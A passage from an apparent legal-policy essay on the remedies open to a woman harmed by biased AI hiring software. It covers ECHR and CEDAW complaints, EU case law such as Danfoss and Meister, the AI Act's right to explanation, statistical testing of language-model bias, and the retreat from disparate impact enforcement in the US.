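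If she loses in the highest national court available to her, she has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. She would argue that the state failed to protect her, for instance because the judges refused to make the employer explain its software. She would have to connect this complaint to another Convention right, and the Convention contains no right to a job. The Court accepts that decisions about employment can affect private life, but in *Denisov v. Ukraine* (2018) it required serious consequences, and one missed interview probably would not be enough.

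The CEDAW Committee has no such requirement, since Article 11 of the Convention covers employment. It can hear a complaint if the state has joined the Optional Protocol and the woman has exhausted domestic remedies, except those that would take unreasonably long or be unlikely to help. It will not consider a matter that another international body has examined, so she generally has to choose between Strasbourg and the Committee. She must also have argued sex discrimination in the domestic courts. In *Kayhan v. Turkey* (2006), the Committee rejected a complaint by a teacher who had lost her job for wearing a headscarf, because she had not raised that argument in the Turkish courts. This rule could bar a complaint by a woman who sues over an unfair rejection and learns only afterwards that the software scored men higher.

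The state must give the Committee's findings due consideration and reply within six months. Few national courts have held the findings to be binding, but Spain's Supreme Court did so in 2018. Ángela González Carreño had repeatedly warned the Spanish authorities that her former husband was dangerous before he killed their seven-year-old daughter during an unsupervised visit in 2003. The Committee found against Spain in 2014. When the government did not pay compensation, she sued again, and the Supreme Court awarded her 600,000 euros.

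The Optional Protocol also lets the Committee open an inquiry when it receives reliable information about grave or systematic violations, unless the state has opted out. The Committee used this procedure to examine how Canadian authorities responded to the murders and disappearances of Indigenous women. An inquiry does not require an individual victim, so it is the procedure best suited to stereotyped text on a national scale. But the Committee has opened few inquiries, and it would probably need to see serious harm before treating a government's inaction over chatbots as grave or systematic.

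### Why most cases will never start

A rejected applicant normally sees only her own result. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, applied twice for the same post with a German company, which rejected her without an interview and would not reveal whom it had hired. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law does not entitle a rejected applicant to that information, but that an employer's complete refusal to disclose anything could help to establish a presumption of discrimination.

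Article 86 of the AI Act may help by giving a person affected by a significant decision the right to a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in it. The European Commission's *Article 86*, an online version of the amended Act, places this right in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III and do not apply until December 2027, so companies can argue that the right has no effect until then.

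*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes a two-step process in which a person who gets no proper explanation can then file a complaint. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right to explanation has limited practical significance, partly because data protection law already covers much of the same ground. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and the same reasoning could cover a ranking of CVs. A job applicant could then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Under both AI and data protection law, however, the explanation concerns her own case and would not necessarily reveal that the system ranked men higher.

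Companies often treat logs and instructions as trade secrets. The Court of Justice decided in 2025 that a company cannot rely on secrecy to refuse every explanation, and that a court or data protection authority must weigh the interest in secrecy against the interest in an explanation. An older ruling, *Danfoss* (1989), may be more useful. A Danish employer awarded pay supplements in a way that its workers could not understand. The Court held that, where women earned less on average than men across a fairly large group, an employer with a wholly opaque pay system had to prove that it did not discriminate. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a language model that nobody can explain, if the claimant has figures for women and men.

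Those figures depend on many runs, because a language system can give a different answer each time. The number of letters that a tester needs for each name is roughly:

7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of lukewarm letters for Anna and Adam, and 7.84 is the factor that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. With shares of 60% and 40%, the tester needs about 95 letters for each name, and with 52% and 48%, about 2,450. The deployer can generate that many letters cheaply, but the claimant would need the same model version, instructions and settings. If the company has updated the system since her rejection, or deleted the logs, nobody may be able to repeat the test. A court could treat a company's failure to keep records as evidence against it, much as the judges did with pay systems.

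### The United States

The United States signed CEDAW in 1980, but the Senate has never voted on ratification, so the Convention does not bind the country. The Committee wants states to regulate what their companies do abroad, but it cannot ask this of the United States, where many of the leading providers are based.

American law on indirect discrimination, known there as disparate impact, comes from statute, and the federal government stopped supporting it in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and to give its enforcement low priority. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace complaints, told its staff to close its pending disparate impact cases. In December, the Justice Department repealed its rules against the disparate racial effects of programmes that receive federal money.

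However, the president cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly covered disparate impact in employment since 1991. States can enforce their own laws, and a woman can still sue an employer over software that disadvantages women. But she has to sue without the agency that would once have investigated for her, which is a large loss when the evidence is on the company's computers.

The US federal government has also taken a position on what the text should contain. A July 2025 order on "woke AI" requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats manipulating how models represent race or sex as a departure from that standard. In a December 2025 order, the government criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination because it might force models to produce false results. A provider that raised the number of women among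 its model's fictional surgeons would be acting in the spirit of CEDAW's Article 5, but might have to justify the change when selling to US agencies. Changing the output for European users alone is technically possible but would require maintaining two versions of the product.
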